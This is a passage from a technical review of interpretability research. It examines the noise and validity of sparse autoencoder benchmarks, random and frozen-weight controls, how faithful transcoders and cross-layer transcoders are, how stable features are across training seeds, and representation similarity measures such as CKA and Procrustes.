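| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column applies when researchers test two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2·s. Since Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 × √2·s, or about 3.93·s. On TPP with 50 latents, another SAE would have to score above 0.177, nearly twice this SAE's score, for the difference to exceed that threshold.

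Measuring noise as a share of the total score makes tests with a high baseline look more stable than they are. For automated interpretation, noise is 0.5% of the total score but about 3% of the portion above 71%, the score a model would get by always answering "no".

**Change during training.** Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved. TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs at settings that ablate 50 or more latents, and SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with only ten ablated. Someone who relied on these TPP and SCR scores would conclude that training was making the SAEs worse.

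That conclusion could be correct, because training might split a concept across more latents, which would make the concept harder to remove by ablating a fixed number of them. The decline alone therefore does not show that the tests are wrong.

A second group of SAEs, closer to what researchers usually compare, contained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds. For each of 34 scores, Chanin separated the variation between variants from the variation between seeds and between stages of training. Only seven scores distinguished the variants reliably. Four were basic measures such as mean squared error and explained variance, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL disentanglement. On both SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different variant scored highest for each seed. The variants may have been almost equally good, in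 which case a sound test should not distinguish them, but someone who had trained each variant only once would still have seen one come out ahead.

**Agreement with a known truth.** SynthSAEBench, which Chanin developed with Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features are far more common than others, and about two thirds form hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "pig" can be active only if "mammal" is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the features. The main measure of their true quality is a version of MCC that replaces correlations with cosine similarities between the latents' directions and the true ones. A sound test should rank the SAEs in an order similar to the one this measure gives.

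Sparse probing scores mostly tracked the true quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For features that the SAEs had room to learn, and for combinations involving those features, the rank correlation between the scores and true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87. Sparse probing was less useful for comparing good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

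| Correlation with true quality | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR with ten latents ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though the test otherwise seems acceptable at that setting. TPP, by contrast, agrees best with the truth at 500 latents, but at that setting its score falls during training on Gemma. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Their flaws also weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because two of the five wins for these SAEs were on SCR and TPP.

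On the same artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues again found that reconstruction was a poor guide to feature recovery. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 had almost the same explained variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

The tests that passed the audit also fail to detect some problems. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma SAE so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. A second control had random weights but the same L0 as the original SAE.

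| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on when a latent is active, so they cannot detect that its output has become wrong. Chanin advises against every test that does detect this damage except RAVEL, which Chanin could not check against a known ground truth because RAVEL needs a real language model.

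### SAEs on random networks

The random-weights column shows that an SAE with no training can score well above zero. A different control uses a trained SAE on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens had activated those latents.

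For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Explained variance was also similar in many settings. Scores fell to about chance only when the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

A random network can produce describable latents because it keeps much of the structure of its input. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sparse sum with the same coefficients. A latent that responds to the word "Tuesday" may therefore be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in small simulations. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they did not determine which effect matters more.

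These SAEs might even describe the random networks faithfully, but the result means we can't infer from a high interpretation score that a latent reflects something learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that, in the smallest models, latents from random networks had lower interpretation scores than those from trained networks. They also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy is not evidence of abstraction unless the latent is also interpretable.

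### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE's training. In one control, they froze the decoder at random directions. In another, they froze the encoder's weights and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, they trained a "soft-frozen" decoder, keeping each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

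| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On an automated interpretation test where guessing would score 0.50, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

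It is too strong to say that the frozen controls match fully trained SAEs, because the closest control differs from score to score and none comes close on all of them. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with five frozen versions of two designs at three layers across two models, giving 30 comparisons for each score. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases may be due as much to limited data as to the SAEs performing similarly.

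The controls also constrain the SAE less than one would expect from their names. Chanin's shuffling experiment shows that sparse probing ignores the decoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder, which is the part being tested. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for sparse probing. It scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing, so it achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. In automated interpretation, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

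The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. If a random direction r and a true feature f are perpendicular and both have length 1, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. This is true, but it does not make the directions random. Even their strictest limit, 0.95, allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

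RAVEL also has little room to show a difference between fully trained SAEs and the controls at the other two layers tested. The fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, barely more than the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing, and the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

The controls are still useful because they show how much of a score an SAE can get without learning the part in question. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each metric.

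### Transcoders replace a computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders, which instead predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer of latents. Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders and trace how one latent affects another. The circuits they find belong to this replacement model, and they need a further argument to show that the original model works the same way.

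*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains why using a transcoder is riskier than using an SAE. An SAE's dictionary of activations can be awkward without being misleading, but a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's, and that mechanism may fail on new inputs.

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

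y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that detected p and produced the whole output, although the layer itself processed p like any other input. Training for sparsity favours this solution because the memorised answer needs one active latent instead of three.

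A simplified version shows how the mechanisms differ. Suppose the special latent computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes its value to each of the first three outputs. On p it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If x1 falls to 0.5, the true layer gives 0.5, 1, 1, but the special latent gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because x1 affects the second and third outputs, which should not depend on it.

The Jacobian, the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input, shows this difference. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, and the memorising latent disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as very preliminary. Training could also lower the penalty by changing the transcoder's Jacobian in ways that don't make the transcoder more faithful, and a perfect match may not be desirable in real models,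 where neurons often share several features.

### Why cross-layer transcoders can take a shortcut

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the original model's. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This avoids repeating the same feature at each layer and makes circuits smaller, but it also loosens the limit on the mechanism, because an early latent can write a late result directly.

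*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the shortcut in a network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for inputs of 1 or −1. Its first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h equals 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

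i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 inputs, reproduced every output. The per-layer transcoder used second-layer latents that read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from a, b, c and d.

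Intervening on e distinguishes the two accounts. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 in the real network changes i to 0. In the cross-layer account, i does not depend on e, so it should stay at 1.

The training loss encourages the shortcut. The sparsity penalty applies to a latent when it is active, and having that latent write to further layers adds little to the penalty. In the common version, the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the latent's output directions. Writing with strength 1 to each of four layers therefore gives a penalty of √4 = 2 instead of 4. A separate latent in a later layer would usually add more.

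Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contributions grew steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from different research groups, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

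The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer circuit included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no such latents in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the cross-layer explanation could still be correct, because the model's true mechanism is unknown.

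Readers who replied online questioned the demonstration and its importance. One asked for inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the cross-layer replacement and the network give different outputs. This reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting, but replied that two mechanisms can give the same output on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The intervention on e supports their reply, because the replacement wrongly predicts its effect even on familiar inputs.

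Another reader objected that a single layer could compute the whole function and that the licence example shows only one missed feature. The researchers replied that the network they built uses two steps, so a one-step account of it is wrong however well it predicts. They agreed that more case studies were needed.

A third reply concerns the researchers' preferred fix, which was to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to. This would remove the reduced penalty in the example above, but the researchers had not tried it. The reader who replied had tried it on the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. This is an informal report of one experiment, but it suggests that the reduced penalty is not the main cause, or that removing it is not enough. The reader's penalty also passed through a function that levels off, so further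 outputs from an already active latent may still have added little to the penalty.

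## Whether the same features return in another training run

Researchers often treat a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a property of the network. If it is one, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed should find it again. This test retrains only the SAE, so it is narrower than testing whether two separately trained networks have similar layers.

### Matching two dictionaries

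Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore match the latents before they compare them:

1. Scale every decoder direction to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each direction in the first SAE and each direction in the second. For directions of length 1, this is the dot product.
3. Match the latents. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent its most similar counterpart, even if several latents share one. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart once and maximises the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently.
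4. Report the mean similarity of the matched pairs, or the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

The two matching rules can disagree. Suppose the first SAE has directions a1 and a2, and the second has b1 and b2:

| | b1 = (1, 0) | b2 = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| a2 = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a1 and a2 with b1. The mean similarity is 0.9, and both latents pass the threshold. One-to-one matching has to pair a2 with b2, so the mean falls to 0.8 and only half of the latents pass. Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on which SAE the matching starts from, since starting from b1 and b2 gives a mean of 0.8.

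The same mean similarity can occur with different shares of pairs above a threshold. A mean of 0.8 could come from pairs that all have a similarity of 0.8, or from a set in which half of the pairs match perfectly and half have a similarity of 0.6. The share above 0.7 would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder weights and decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama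 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its nearest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

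Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and want researchers to report consistency routinely. They use the cosine version of MCC to compare two learned dictionaries. For n directions in each, all of length 1, the score is

PW-MCC = (1/n) max over π of Σ |a_i · b_π(i)|

where π is a one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This does not contradict the figure of 42%, because it is a mean similarity and the dictionaries were half the size. Song and colleagues had also chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

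Common features returned more reliably than rare ones. Mean similarity was 0.51 for latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most active group. Matched latents with higher similarity also tended to have closer meanings. A language model rated how alike their descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 8.3 to pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 to pairs below 0.11.

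An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matching agree | Shared, with both similarities above 0.7 |
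|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction. The middle column is weak evidence that a feature has returned, because a latent's best counterpart can still be a poor match. In a ReLU SAE, for example, the counterpart of a latent for medical words was a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

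### The probability that a feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs does not reveal whether a missing feature is unusual or was merely absent from one run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

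p_i = (1/N) Σ_k [max over j of cos(e_i, e_j^(k)) ≥ 0.7]

Here e_i is the decoder direction of feature i in the anchor, e_j^(k) is direction j in SAE k, and N is 95. The bracket equals 1 if SAE k has a direction similar enough to e_i, and 0 otherwise. A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The formula uses nearest-neighbour matching, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches.

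On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen stable features to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger number of unstable features more than compensated for their lower activity. Zeroing the stable features still harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

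Stable and unstable features also responded to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

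Reappearance rates also distinguish trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretation failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features remained stable. A high reappearance rate is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a convincing description.

### When the subspace returns but the directions do not

Two SAEs can describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose some activations lie in a plane, between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. One SAE uses the directions u1 = (1, 0) and u2 = (0, 1). Another uses the same pair turned by 45°, with one sign reversed: v1 = (0.71, 0.71) and v2 = (0.71, −0.71). Both reconstruct the point (3, 1) exactly:

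(3, 1) = 3·u1 + 1·u2 = 2.83·v1 + 1.41·v2

Both pairs span the same plane and use two latents with positive activations, so a TopK loss does not favor either pair. Yet their best one-to-one match has a mean similarity of only 0.71. This basis ambiguity also occurs in three dimensions. The directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis. A threshold of 0.7 would count all three features as lost.

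Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The few dimensions that captured most of the variation in one SAE's unstable directions described the unstable directions of other SAEs almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

However, the shared region is large. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the layer's full size, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. We can therefore infer little about what any particular feature in the region represents from knowing that the region recurs.

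Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that basis ambiguity can produce the same pattern. They generated activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Theory predicts this difference. Song and colleagues use a result that guarantees a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features, if the data are varied enough and no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation. Three feature directions in a plane violate the second condition if two can be active at once. For example, (1, 1) is both the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a multiple of (0.71, 0.71). Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

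### Whether matched features do the same work

Two latents can have the same decoder direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when researchers remove them. Li worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into representations. The test removes a feature's contribution from one layer, runs the rest of the model and records the change in output, δ. It then does the same for the feature's match in another SAE, which gives δ′. Summing over images,

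output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much would only just pass.

| Model and layer | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Pass rate among those above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 79% | 70% | 89% |

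In these three settings, no pair passed unless its encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7. This supports the usual threshold as a minimum requirement, but up to 41% of the pairs that met it still failed. No pair passed in the controls, in which Li either matched features with an SAE whose decoder directions were random or shuffled the matches among trained features.

In the most telling control, Li copied an SAE and moved the encoder weights from one latent to another. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though every decoder direction still had a perfect match, so a study that compared only decoder directions would have reported perfect consistency.

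Li also derived a cheaper test, which measures how closely the two features' contributions agree at the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' activations across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c and r are both 1, ρ must be at least 0.875 for the error to stay within 0.25. This test wrongly predicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One pair passed it but repeatedly failed the output test on new images, so it is not a complete substitute for the output test.

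These results also suggest that a recurring subspace may not be enough to recover a missing feature. Li tried to replace each feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 pairs fell below the 0.7 threshold, and the replacement succeeded for at most 11 of them. A combination can reproduce a missing feature's direction, but it also has to be active on the right inputs. Li studied image models and used different SAEs from Gerasimov and colleagues, so the same test on GPT-2 could turn out differently.

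In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) argue that features can have stable effects even when their directions change. They trained small networks to solve physics equations, then trained three SAEs on each network. Matched directions had a mean similarity of only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% exceeded 0.7. Random directions could score up to about 0.31, because each SAE had 512 latents in 128 dimensions. They report that removing a feature had similarly localised effects across networks trained from different seeds. But they used one SAE per network for this test, so they did not check whether another SAE would give features with the same effects.

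### Making features more stable

The choice of SAE affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

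In this comparison, the more stable designs reconstructed activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps partly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active.

Pooling features from several runs avoided most of the loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool, built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on sparse probing and automated interpretation, and slightly worse on SCR and TPP. The drawback is the compute needed to train the source SAEs.

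Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead added a penalty on large weights to the training loss. In TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model, the share of active, well-formed latents that returned across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, with 40 latents active per token, the penalty also reduced the number of usable latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the share did, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

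Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to change the text it generates. Among features with a valid description, the success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. All 300 sampled features had a valid description without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents.

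In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) restricted where an SAE's directions can lie by requiring each one to be a weighted average of data points. Ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had a mean similarity of about 0.5 across seeds. Archetypal SAEs were much more consistent, which Fel and colleagues attributed to the restriction.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the result to initialisation. Each archetypal SAE began with directions at the centres of clusters in the data, and the clustering produced the same centres every time, so two runs had identical dictionaries before training began. They distinguish stability, in which two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start with different dictionaries converge.

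To test for stabilisation, they trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the mean nearest-neighbour similarity was about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.65 for archetypal ones. In this setting, the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. It could still help in other models, but this result means that the original comparison cannot establish that it does.

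Their second objection is that cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so an offset shared by two directions can make them look more alike. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. Real activations have an average far from zero. In DINOv2, the cluster centres had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.30, which fell to about 0 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

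Shared starting points may affect other comparisons too. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues present, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated random directions, so some of the reported agreement may come from initialisation.

### Consistent but unfaithful features

Agreement between SAEs that start from different random weights can be misleading, because every run minimises the same loss function and can make the same mistake. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the dictionary with no latent for mammals in general had the lower loss, so runs that minimised the loss would all learn that dictionary.

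Dictionaries that differ between runs can still contain the right features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 known features. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. Part of the gap arises because the first score covers only the 80 best-matched latents, while the second also includes the 80 spare ones, which can differ between runs even if every run finds all the true features.

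A feature may be correct and perfectly consistent but play no part in the network's answer. In the extended XOR network, the outgoing weight of h3 does not affect the hidden layer's activations, so an SAE trained on those activations from a given seed would learn the same features whether or not the output used h3.

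## Comparing whole representations between networks

Researchers can also compare whole layers of two networks by running both networks on the same inputs and checking whether the activations are arranged in the same way. This doesn't require splitting the layers into features and matching them one by one. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the comparison pairs activations by input.

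### Five measures and what they ignore

Put each layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Call the two tables X and Y. The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

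Four other measures are common:

- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of units in each layer that makes the two sums correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.
- **Procrustes distance** rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.
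- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.
- **Nearest-neighbour overlap** finds each input's k closest inputs in each network and reports the share that the two networks have in common.

The XOR network shows how much the choice matters. Multiplying h2 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from −2 to −0.2, leaves the output unchanged for every input. Before rescaling, the centred values over the four inputs are −1, 0, 0 and 1 for h1, and −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75 for h2. Linear CKA between the original and rescaled hidden layers is 161.25 / (2.56 × 76.35), or 0.82.

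| Measure | Changes it ignores | Score for the rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, and scaling all units equally | 0.82 |
| Procrustes, with both tables scaled to the same size | Rotation, and scaling all units equally | Squared distance of 0.20, where 0 is identical and 2 is the maximum |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order | 1 |
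| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps the same neighbours | 1 |

CKA falls because rescaling raises h2's share of the layer's variance from 27% to 97%. The rescaling changes the activations but not what the network computes, so the lower CKA doesn't mean that the two networks compute different things.

A measure that ignores every linear map can also fail to distinguish layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, weighted sums of its units can usually reproduce any pattern over those inputs, so CCA gives almost any two such layers a perfect score.

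### Testing the measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. In one test, they deleted principal components (the directions along which activations vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with those that accounted for the least variation. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds. A probe for positive or negative sentiment scored 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

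| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage because its formula squares the covariances, so the largest components dominate the score. CCA, by contrast, was too sensitive to the random seed. For two BERT models differing only in seed, the CCA distance between their seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

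Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance tracked differences in accuracy across thousands of representations. On the language tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. Procrustes was the most consistent, but none of the three had a correlation above 0.13 with accuracy on unfamiliar sentences involving numbers.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether similarity correlates with differences in accuracy or output between networks that differ only in their random seed. Three use groups of networks trained differently, for example on correct or random labels, and check whether similarity is higher within groups than between them. The last checks whether similarity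 falls as layers get further apart. The table gives results for one network and dataset in each domain.

| Measure | Graphs: outputs | Text: outputs | Images: outputs | Graphs: labels | Text: labels | Images: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
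| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
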